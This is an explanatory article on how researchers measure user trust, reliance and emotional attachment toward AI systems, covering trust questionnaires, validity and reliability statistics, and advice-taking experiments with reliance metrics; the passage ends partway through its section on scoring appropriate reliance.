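# Measuring trust in AI and attachment to AI: which measures are valid

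## What trust, reliance and attachment are, and what makes a measure valid

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) and emotional attachment to it are psychological states that users can develop. Trust helps determine whether a person acts on an AI system's output. Attachment is a bond, more familiar between people, that some users form with chatbots and companion apps. Organisations that deploy AI want to know whether users trust it too much or too little, and whether they have come to need it emotionally. Researchers cannot observe either state directly, so they infer it from questionnaires, behaviour in experimental tasks, usage records, bodily signals such as sweating and heart rate, and recordings of brain activity, and the results often disagree.

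Research on trust in machines predates today's AI, and its standard examples come from ships, cockpits and factories. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much of the field still builds on, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review also describes paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Whether a rise in a trust score is good therefore depends on whether people trusted the automation too little, as in the mills, or too much, as on the ship.

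### Two definitions of trust

Lee and See define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve ..." when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent may be a person or a machine. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives an older definition from the study of organisations. It defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions because one expects them to do something that matters, whether or not one can check up on them.

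Defining trust as an attitude leads to different questions than defining it as a willingness. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, use the example of a driver who says she trusts her car's navigation to find the best route in rush hour and then stays on her usual road. A researcher interested in the attitude would ask her how likely the suggested route is to get her there on time. A researcher interested in willingness would ask whether she will take it this morning, when she has a job interview at nine. The interview and her confidence in her own knowledge of the roads can change her willingness to take the route without changing her opinion of the navigation.

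Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile the definitions by treating willingness as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk of the situation. They conclude that the common survey question "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures only the attitude. This reconciliation is useful, but it differs from Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model, in which willingness forms first and perceived risk comes in later, when the person decides whether to act on that willingness. Mayer and colleagues also call the willingness an attitude.

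This distinction bears on whether a questionnaire should mention stakes at all. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey of 57 clinicians in which 75% expressed some or strong trust in AI for stable ward patients, but only 44% did so for critically ill patients in intensive care. The difference could be because the clinicians think AI performs worse on very sick patients, or because they think it performs equally well in both settings but are less willing to take the risk of relying on it in intensive care.

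Many studies of trust in AI don't define trust. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers that reported experiments on trust in AI. Only 22 defined the term, and they used eleven different definitions. All eleven treated trust as an attitude, but only three mentioned vulnerability. Vereschak and colleagues argue that trust without vulnerability should be called confidence. For example, a patient who accepts a nearly harmless treatment for a mild illness has confidence in the doctor's suggestion, but accepting it would take trust if the side effects could be serious. By that standard, an experiment whose participants lose nothing when the AI is wrong may be measuring confidence rather than trust.

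Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. They argue that trust requires a partner capable of goodwill or of honouring a commitment, so people can only rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair. Mayer and colleagues similarly say that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because no other party is involved. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) reply in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that how people regard AI is a separate question. They cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That is probably enough for measurement, because the attitude being measured is the user's, whether or not the machine deserves it.

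### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness in one case

Lee and See place trust in a sequence borrowed from the psychology of attitudes. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. A system is trustworthy if it merits trust, which depends on how well it works and what its makers built it to do.

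Suppose a hospital has a tool that flags patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor has seen it raise false alarms and distrusts it. One night it flags a patient. Checking the notes herself would take twenty minutes and other patients are waiting, so she orders the treatment the tool recommends. The hospital's log now shows one accepted recommendation, while a questionnaire the next day would show low trust. Both records are correct, but an analyst who used the log to measure trust would wrongly conclude that she trusts the tool. Neither record shows whether the patient actually had sepsis.

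Time pressure can also lower reliance. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. Time pressure seems to favor whichever option takes less effort, so it raises reliance when the tool runs by default and checking it is slow, and lowers reliance when switching the tool on is slow.

Other circumstances can also separate trust from reliance. Vereschak and colleagues describe a patient who follows a doctor's advice without trust because there is no alternative, and one who trusts the advice but cannot afford the treatment. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Such cases do not fit the usual working assumption that high trust leads to reliance and a lack of trust leads to rejection. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) adopt this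 assumption in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of 223 dermatologists. How often it holds is an empirical question. Küper and colleagues also distinguish reliance from appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Everett and colleagues separate actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, since a system can look better or worse than it is. Mayer and colleagues divide perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (whether the other party means well by me) and integrity (whether it keeps to principles I accept). Benevolence and integrity fit machines less well than ability does. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that Lee and See's version for automation instead uses performance (how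 well the system works), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). The night doctor might rate the sepsis tool's performance as decent and still suspect that the hospital bought it to cut staff, and a single trust score would blend those two opinions.

To find out whether someone trusts a system too much, a researcher has to compare their trust with what the system can do. Lee and See call the match between the two calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and they use "distrust" to mean trust that falls short of them. They also define resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and functional specificity, which is how well trust distinguishes between a system's functions, for example between its results in adults and in children. A doctor who gives nearly the same rating to a tool that catches 60% of sepsis cases and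 to one that catches 95% has poor resolution. A trust rating alone doesn't measure any of these properties, and a rating of 5 out of 7 has no natural equivalent as a percentage of cases correct.

### Attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth tested it by watching how one-year-olds behaved when a parent left the room and came back, and later researchers extended it to adult couples. In this theory, attachment is an emotional bond with a particular partner, and it has four classic signs.

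People who are attached to a partner seek closeness to it. With a chatbot, that might mean opening the app on waking and keeping it open through the day. They turn to the partner for comfort when frightened or upset, using it as a "safe haven". They also use it as a "secure base", which means they feel secure enough to explore because they have it. For example, someone might dare to go to a party because they can talk it over with the chatbot afterwards. They show separation distress when they lose access to the partner or that access is threatened, as when a company closes the service.

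Any one of these signs can occur without attachment. A programmer might open a chatbot forty times a day for work and be very upset by an outage before a deadline. If an equivalent product would end her distress, she was missing the service rather than that particular chatbot. In attachment, the signs occur together and concern one partner that the person does not regard as replaceable. The secure base also helps to separate attachment from emotional dependence, which means needing an AI for emotional support to a degree that may displace other sources or cause harm. Usage records might look much the same whether a bond helps someone go to a party or keeps them at home.

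Trust and attachment can occur separately because trust requires a goal and a risk, whereas attachment requires a particular partner. An accountant may trust a tax program with a client's money and switch to a competitor next year without regret. A lonely user may know that a companion chatbot invents facts, and would never take medical advice from it, but would still grieve if it disappeared. Trust and attachment probably also respond to different events. A run of wrong answers ought to lower trust fairly quickly but may not affect attachment, while an update that alters a chatbot's manner could distress attached users without changing its accuracy.

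Everett and colleagues note that some researchers divide trust into a cognitive part, based on evidence of the other's capacities, and an affective part, based on an emotional response. Affective trust is close to attachment, so a questionnaire with a lot of warm wording could measure either. Benevolence in the model of Mayer and colleagues differs from attachment to AI because it concerns the trusted party's attachment to the person who trusts, not that person's attachment to the trusted party.

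### Measurement reliability and validity

Kohn and colleagues describe trust as a latent variable, which researchers must infer from its effects, and the same is true of attachment. A score is therefore evidence about a person's state, and anyone who uses it needs reasons to think it reflects that state. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) judge in *Trust in automated vehicles* that measures of trust often lack this justification.

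Measurement reliability is the consistency of scores, across the items of a questionnaire or across repeated testing. Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines measurement reliability as a ratio:

measurement reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in people's scores reflects real differences between them and 20% is noise. If ten users fill in a trust questionnaire on Monday and again on Wednesday, with no contact with the system in between, and their ranking changes completely, the questionnaire is too noisy to use. The users must have no contact with the system because contact can change their trust. Walker and colleagues discuss a study of 15 drivers who tried adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on ten drives over two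 months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Inconsistent scores between the first two drives could therefore have reflected real changes in trust that differed from driver to driver, rather than a noisy questionnaire.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after, and only that concept. Consistent scores don't establish it, because twelve rewordings of one question will produce consistent answers whatever the question is about. A measure can fail by covering too little. For example, an "attachment" scale made up only of questions about frequency of use leaves out comfort, the secure base and separation. A measure can also fail by including something other than the concept. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that trust questionnaires often include items such as "I understand what the algorithm should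 do", which may influence trust without being trust. A user who understands a bad system well would score higher on that item.

Researchers test construct validity partly by checking what the scores correlate with. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same concept. People who score high on a new scale of attachment to a chatbot should also score high on an established one, and should report more distress when the service goes down. Discriminant evidence is the absence of a strong relation with measures of different concepts. If the new attachment scale correlates almost perfectly with a trust questionnaire, or with hours of use, researchers have not shown that it measures anything distinct from trust or use.

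Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure predicts an outcome that matters. For example, a hospital could give its radiologists a trust questionnaire in January and in February place some known AI mistakes among the real cases. If radiologists with higher trust scores miss more of the mistakes, the questionnaire has criterion validity for that outcome. If scores and misses are unrelated, the questionnaire may still measure trust accurately, but it does not help the hospital identify who will miss mistakes.

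A questionnaire is valid only for a particular interpretation of its scores and a particular use, and evidence for one use does not automatically carry over to another. Suppose a questionnaire on emotional dependence is scored from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.8. A company gives it to 200 users of one chatbot design and 200 users of another, and the average scores differ by 0.3 points. That difference is three times its standard error (√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

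Now the company wants to use the same questionnaire to flag individual users who score above 5.5. The typical random error in one person's score is the standard deviation times √(1 − 0.8), about 0.45 points. Someone who scores 5.0 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 4.1 to 5.9, a range that includes scores above and below the 5.5 cutoff.

Asking more questions or repeating the test would narrow that range but would not remove a systematic error. Suppose embarrassment leads users to understate their dependence by half a point. If it does so equally for both designs, the error cancels out of the comparison, and the company can still tell which design goes with more dependence. The error does not cancel when the company screens users against a fixed cut-off, so it misses people it meant to find. The comparison could also be biased, because a warmer design might make its users more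 reluctant to admit how much they need it. Screening requires evidence that people who score above 5.5 actually come to more harm than people who score below it, which a comparison of averages does not require.

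## Choosing and giving a trust questionnaire

Researchers who measure trust with a questionnaire have to decide which one to use, how to word it, when to give it and how to score it. Many write their own questions instead of using a published questionnaire. Kohn and colleagues searched the research on trust in automation up to June 2020 and found thirty kinds of measure, sixteen of which relied on self-report. Home-made questions were more common than any published scale, and they often consisted of a single item like "How much do you trust this system?" Such studies are hard to compare because nobody knows whether a 5 on one team's question means the same as a 5 on another's.

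### The Jian scale

The most widely used published questionnaire is a 12-item scale from 2000 by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. It goes by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". One of the seven is "I am familiar with the system", an odd choice because people can be familiar with a machine they distrust.

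Jian and colleagues based their questionnaire on people's judgments about words instead of on a theory. Participants described trust, judged how closely various words related to trust and distrust, and judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers grouped the words into clusters and derived the 12 statements from two of those clusters. Expert reviewers for a database of human-robot interaction scales at George Mason University found that this work met only 6 of their 13 guidelines. The 2000 paper does not define trust, explain how the words became statements, or report any test of the measure's reliability or validity. The reviewers also could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements themselves. Later studies have supplied much of this missing information and testing.

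Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) report in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original survey skews answers towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The skew matters most to anyone who reads a score against a fixed point, for example by treating everything above 4 as trust.

### One score or two

Jian and colleagues had participants rate how close words were in meaning to "trust" and to "distrust". The two sets of ratings were almost perfectly opposed, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.96, and the researchers concluded that trust and distrust are two ends of one dimension. If so, a researcher should reverse the five distrust items, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12. But the correlations are about the meanings of words, so they don't settle whether one person can both trust and distrust the same machine.

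*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the scale on 1,485 US residents, replacing "system" with "AI". Each person watched two videos, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot, and filled in the scale after each. They saw one AI work and the other fail. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The failing chatbot got basic facts wrong, such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

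The researchers then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which compares the correlations between answers with those predicted by a proposed grouping of the items. For a good fit, the RMSEA, an index of misfit, should be below 0.06, and the CFI, an index of relative fit, should be at least 0.95. With all 12 items in one group, the fit was poor, with an RMSEA of 0.157 and a CFI of 0.887. Putting the trust and distrust items in separate groups improved the figures to 0.103 and 0.952. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep all 12 items, average the trust and distrust items separately, and never combine the two averages.

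Two groups clearly fit better than one, but the RMSEA of 0.103 is still above the cutoff. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a preprint by the same team, dropped the items on wariness and familiarity to improve the fit, but it was still inadequate for three of the four videos. The 2025 version no longer recommends dropping those items.

The items could also split because people tend to answer positively and negatively phrased statements differently, whatever the subject. Factor analyses of usability questionnaires have produced similar splits. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but point to how the two scores relate to emotions. In the preprint, trust correlated at 0.40 with positive emotions and distrust at only −0.14. With negative emotions, trust correlated at −0.32 and distrust at 0.46. If distrust were simply trust reversed, its correlation with each type of emotion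 should be equal and opposite to trust's. However, some people give high ratings to everything, which would push all four correlations upwards, and that is the pattern the team found.

The same doubt applies to the correlation between the trust and distrust scores. It was −0.67 across all responses, partly because half the responses concerned a failing AI, which lowered trust and raised distrust. The preprint's means and standard deviations imply that among people who watched the same video, the correlation averaged only about −0.4. That is much weaker than −0.95, but a habit of giving high ratings would also weaken the correlation.

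Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust and distrust can coexist, and give the example of a user who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts the scientific references it supplies. This example may only show that asking about trust in the chatbot as a whole is too vague. If a researcher asked the same user only about the references, the user might report distrust and little trust.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath et al., 2025) reports similar data but recommends averaging all 12 items, because the answers were highly consistent overall. In each of its two studies, 270 US participants read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan. The first study varied how well the application performed, and the second varied its integrity. Average trust was 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for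 the better version. The items again split into trust and distrust, and the item on wariness belonged partly to both.

Their measure of consistency was Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of measurement reliability. In its standardised form it depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The scale's alpha was 0.94 in both studies, but a high alpha doesn't show that the items measure one thing. Suppose the seven trust items correlate with one another at 0.7, and so do the five distrust items, but each trust item correlates with each reverse-scored distrust item at only 0.4. The average correlation is then about 0.54 and alpha is 0.93, even though the scale has two distinct parts.

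Reporting separate trust and distrust scores is probably safer, because a combined score hides differences that can matter in practice. For example, a newcomer with no opinion of a chatbot might average 2 on both the trust and distrust items, while an experienced user with mixed feelings averages 4.0 on trust and 4.8 on distrust. After the distrust items are reversed, both users have a combined score of 3.67. Yet the newcomer may need practice with the chatbot, while the experienced user may have found a fault that somebody should fix.

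Both validation studies tested the scale by comparing a good system with an obviously bad one. Almost any question about trust would have detected that difference. Neither study shows whether the scale could distinguish a system that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 95%.

### Whether another scale would give the same answer

The main theory-based alternative is a 2017 scale by Chancey and colleagues, which has separate items for performance, process and purpose, the three bases of trust in Lee and See's account. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the Jian scale using data from 129 students in four flight-simulation experiments. The students monitored gauges with the help of an imperfect alarm and rated the alarm on both scales. The multilevel analysis separated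 differences between people from changes within one person across trials.

The Jian and Chancey trust scales were only weakly related. Jian's trust items predicted all three of Chancey's scores, with small to medium effects, while the distrust items predicted none. The experiments' results also depended on the scale. In one experiment, a heavier workload lowered trust on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale. In another, students who did three tasks at once reported more trust than students who did two, but only on the Jian scale. The sample was small and the alarm being tested was much simpler than a chatbot, but these results are a good reason not to treat scores from different trust scales as interchangeable.

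In the 2024 preprint, Scharowski and colleagues also tested an eight-item scale that Hoffman and colleagues recommend for AI. It correlated at 0.93 with Jian's trust items. That agreement is less informative than it looks, because Hoffman and colleagues drew on existing questionnaires, including Jian's, so some of it comes from asking similar questions twice. The Hoffman scale fit a single factor fairly well (RMSEA 0.073, CFI 0.986), and mostly did so for each video separately. It is a reasonable choice for someone who wants one trust score and doesn't need to measure distrust.

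People's answers also don't always distinguish between the qualities that subscales are named after. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) uses an 11-item scale by Choung and colleagues covering benevolence, integrity and competence. Scores for benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, and the researchers merged them into one score for "human-like trust" while keeping competence separate. Those data could not have supported a claim that users doubt an AI's integrity but not its benevolence.

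In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies that measured trust with several items. They suggest choosing a measure partly by how human-like the system is. They expect emotional trust to matter more for a companionable assistant that people use constantly, and judgements of competence to matter more where a mistake could kill someone. This is a hypothesis, but a sensible starting point. For example, a hospital choosing a questionnaire for a diagnostic tool has little use for items about warmth.

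### Scales made for language models

Several teams have recently written questionnaires for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, gave theirs to 1,000 Americans and ended up with six items in two groups. The group they call "closeness" covers sharing worries about one's wellbeing with an LLM and feeling dismay without one. They call the other "reliance", although its items are self-reports rather than records of behaviour. The two groups correlated at 0.94 in the final analysis, so they share about 88% of their variance, and researchers may gain little by separating them. The closeness items also come close to measuring attachment, which has its own questionnaires.

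Respondents seem to have misread the item "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". People who defer to an LLM should disagree with this item, but those who agreed with it tended to score higher on the other trust items. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people reacted to the opening clause and ignored the rest, yet the item remains in the scale. Asking ten users to explain their answers aloud would probably have revealed the problem before the survey went out.

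This questionnaire also mixes trust with use. The 479 of 1,000 respondents who had never used an LLM averaged 7.4 points, close to the minimum of 6, while users averaged 14.6. One item is about investing a lot of time in improving prompts, which non-users can hardly claim to do. Their low scores therefore probably reflect inexperience more than distrust.

*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models* introduces the PT-LLM-8, which asks about the LLM a person uses most. Its eight items cover truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. The preprint recommends using the overall score, and single items when a specific dimension is of interest. Single items could help a company learn what its users doubt. The scale measures how trustworthy an LLM seems, which may differ from how much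 a person trusts it. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) nevertheless adds up ratings on the same eight dimensions and calls the total "trust".

Some of those ratings can't be based on experience. For example, one item in the Spanish study is about whether the LLM will handle personal data securely. Respondents can't learn that by talking to the LLM, so they must rely on the company's reputation, the news or a guess.

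In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) present a scale made specifically for health advice from AI. They argue that the Jian scale measures trust in technology in general, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom has to decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice. Their scale measures trust and distrust separately. Its scores should be easier to interpret for health advice than those from a general scale, but researchers couldn't use them to compare a health chatbot with a coding assistant.

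### Wording the questions

Most researchers adapt an existing scale to their own system. Vereschak and colleagues, cited by Scharowski and colleagues, estimate that in more than half of publications, researchers modify the items of the scales they use. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025), which covers the Jian scale, warns that such changes can easily undermine a scale's validity.

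Replacing "system" or "automation" with "AI" in a questionnaire may change the scores, because the term for a technology affects how people judge it. An item such as "The AI is reliable" is also ambiguous, since one respondent may be thinking of the product on the screen and another of AI in general. Scharowski and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues show that the Jian scale works reasonably well with "AI" in its items. Neither team gave the original and new wordings to separate groups, so they could not tell how much the change affects the scores.

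It is usually better to name the product and the task. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of students, found that trust depended on the task and on how easily the student could check the result. A student who trusts ChatGPT to proofread an essay but not to find references cannot accurately answer the item "I can trust ChatGPT". Naming the task in every item would change the scale further, so one compromise is to name it in the instructions ("Please answer about using ChatGPT to find references") and leave the items nearly intact.

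Better wording won't help if people have never tested the chatbot they are rating. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, average trust fell from 4.6 for the accurate chatbot to 2.0 for the inaccurate one, but any viewer could see that the inaccurate chatbot was wrong to say 50 is bigger than 5,000. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. The fall in scores therefore shows that the scale picks up errors people notice, but not that trust would fall if a chatbot gave wrong but plausible answers about tax law.

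To learn what a rating is based on, researchers can also ask how often the person has checked the chatbot's answers and what they found. They can also let people skip questions they have no basis for answering. Kohn and colleagues describe a 16-item scale for robots, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, that allows this. Skipped items leave gaps in the data, but that is better than recording ratings that have no basis.

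### When to ask, and how often

A questionnaire given before people use a system measures what they expect of it. One given during use interrupts the task and can worsen performance, and one given afterwards depends on memory. Researchers who want a baseline should ask about people's general tendency to trust machines. McGrath and colleagues found that this tendency was related to trust in particular AI applications, while the tendency to trust other people mostly was not.

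Researchers must also decide whether to measure trust in general or trust in one situation. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* reports that the two are separable. In the 2024 preprint by Scharowski and colleagues, though, situational trust correlated at 0.86 with Jian's trust items when people answered both right after a video. A separate situational scale may therefore add little when everyone has just watched the same event.

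Twelve items are too many to ask every few minutes, so McGrath and colleagues made a short form from three of them, which ask how far people feel confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. They chose items that tracked the full scale and people's stated intention to follow the AI's recommendations. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 participants, some people answered the short form and others the full scale. Both versions distinguished the better assistant from the worse one and predicted intentions about equally well. (Whether trust scores predict actual behaviour is a separate question.)

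The short form contains no distrust items, so it avoids the dispute over scoring but can't detect distrust. It is meant for repeated use, but each participant in these studies answered it only once. Its alpha was 0.97, which implies that its three items correlate with one another at about 0.9. People evidently treat them as almost the same question, so one item might be enough.

Kohn and colleagues note that one item from a longer scale often predicts outcomes as well as the whole scale, provided the scale measures a single thing. They recommend taking the item from a validated scale instead of writing a new one. An even simpler method is to ask people only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since they were last asked.

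Asking a single item repeatedly is best for tracking how trust changes. Suppose fifty people do ten tasks with a chatbot that makes an obvious mistake on the sixth. Ratings after each task might show that average trust starts at 5, falls to 3 after the mistake and recovers to 4.5. A 12-item scale given only at the end would also average about 4.5, but it would not show the fall.

However, one person's answer to a single item is noisy. If the item's standard deviation is 1.3 and its measurement reliability is 0.7, the typical random error is about 0.7 points in one answer and about 1 point in the difference between two answers. A one-point fall in one user's rating could therefore easily be noise. Across fifty people, the error in the average change shrinks to about 0.14 points, so an average fall of one point would be convincing. Repeating the item doesn't correct misunderstandings, since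 someone who misreads it will probably misread it each time.

A long scale given once is better for comparing two products or two groups of users at one point in time. It covers more of what people mean by trust, can separate trust from distrust, and allows comparison with other studies that used the same wording. Many studies can use both, asking people to rate "I can trust [product name]" after each task and giving them the full scale at the end. If people's last single rating differs a lot from their average on the full scale's trust items a minute later, the earlier single ratings may not be a good measure of trust.

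## Building a task that measures reliance on AI advice

Even a well-chosen questionnaire records only what people say about an AI. To test whether they act on its output, researchers give them decisions to make, show them the AI's advice and record what they do with it. Researchers need to design the task as carefully as they would word a questionnaire, because a person can give the same answer as the AI without having relied on it.

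### The two-step task

In the usual design, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system and first used it to study how people take advice from each other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance on AI, and in 20 of them people decided in two or more steps.

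A typical example comes from Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, an online experiment with 348 people. One of its tasks was to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants read the profile, predicted yes or no, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation mentioned, which showed that they had read it. Finally, they predicted again and gave a second confidence rating. (Some participants saw advice from three or five AIs, one after another.)

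Tsuchiya and Baba chose tasks that people get right 60–70% of the time on their own, and set the AI's accuracy at 70%. The tasks have to be hard enough for people to benefit from advice, and the AI has to be wrong often enough that people have mistakes to reject.

Participants should also have something to lose. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions and earned an extra £0.10 for each correct decision. The researchers added the bonus to create the vulnerability that Lee and See's definition of trust requires. The chance of missing out on ten pence makes participants only very mildly vulnerable, but without it they could have clicked through the questions and lost nothing.

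### Counting agreements and switches

Suppose two reviewers each work through the same 100 yes-or-no cases, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and give the same first answers. Before seeing the AI's advice, each reviewer is right in 70 cases, and the AI is right in 80. Both the reviewer and the AI are right in 58 cases, only the reviewer in 12, only the AI in 22, and neither in 8. Because each case has only two possible answers, the reviewer and the AI also agree when both are wrong, so they initially agree in 66 cases and disagree in 34.

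Reviewer A switches to the AI's answer in 16 of the 22 cases where only the AI is right, and in 6 of the 12 where only the reviewer is right. Reviewer B always follows the AI. Neither changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

The two simplest measures ignore who is right:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases

switch fraction = answers switched to the AI's ÷ cases of initial disagreement

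A's agreement fraction is 88 ÷ 100, or 0.88, but this overstates A's reliance because it includes 66 cases in which A would have matched the AI without seeing any advice. The switch fraction leaves those cases out, and for A it is 22 ÷ 34, or 0.65. The two fractions can also differ widely in real data. In the study by He and colleagues, participants ended up agreeing with the AI in about 67% of cases but switched to its answer in only 45% of initial disagreements.

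### When the answer is a number

People who estimate a quantity can move part of the way towards the advice, which a count of switches can't capture. Researchers use the weight of advice instead:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's advice − first answer)

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. A negative weight means she moved her estimate away from the advice.

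This formula doesn't work well when the first answer is equal or close to the advice. If the pathologist starts at 60%, the formula divides by zero. If she starts at 59% and ends at 62%, the weight is 3, although she has barely changed her mind. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn that clipping can distort the average and hide how far people really moved.

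They also discuss an alternative that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the first and final answers by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final answer to the advice. However, it ignores the direction of the change. In the example, a pathologist who moves from 40% towards the AI's 60% and stops at 45% scores 5 ÷ (5 + 15), or 0.25. A pathologist who moves away from the advice, from 40% to 30%, scores 10 ÷ (10 + 30), which is also 0.25.

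Rosbach and colleagues avoided both ratios in part of their analysis. They had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction, and found that the AI's prediction had almost as much weight as the expert's first estimate. This method needs many estimates, but a single very small denominator can't distort the result.

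An average weight can also conceal different patterns. A weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or that people adopt it fully in 30% of cases and ignore it in the rest. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) had more than 1,100 people answer yes-or-no questions online, using a slider that also recorded their confidence. All the advice came from the average answers of earlier participants, but the screen attributed it either to an AI or to humans. The label affected how often people moved their answer but made little difference to how far they moved it when they did. A researcher who uses weight of advice should therefore report both the share of answers that changed and the average weight among those answers.

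The weight also doesn't show whether people gave the advice as much influence as it deserved. Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that moving halfway toward the advice (a weight of 0.5) is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent, and research in which people moved only about 30% of the way. Moving halfway is sensible if the person and the AI are about equally accurate, but it is too little if the AI's errors are usually much smaller than the person's.

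According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), weight of advice is the only one of these measures that extends beyond discrete choices, and the few studies of reliance on language models have mostly used true-or-false judgements. Neither format suits a task in which a chatbot drafts a letter. Researchers could split the draft into factual claims and score whether the user keeps each one, but this would not measure reliance on the chatbot for tone or structure.

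### Three ways to score right and wrong

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers also need to know the correct answers. The first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe three views on how to label them. The last two columns below show the number of cases for reviewers A and B.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | A | B |
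|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 16 | 22 |
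| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance | 58 | 58 |

The traditional view looks only at the advice and the final answer:

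over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

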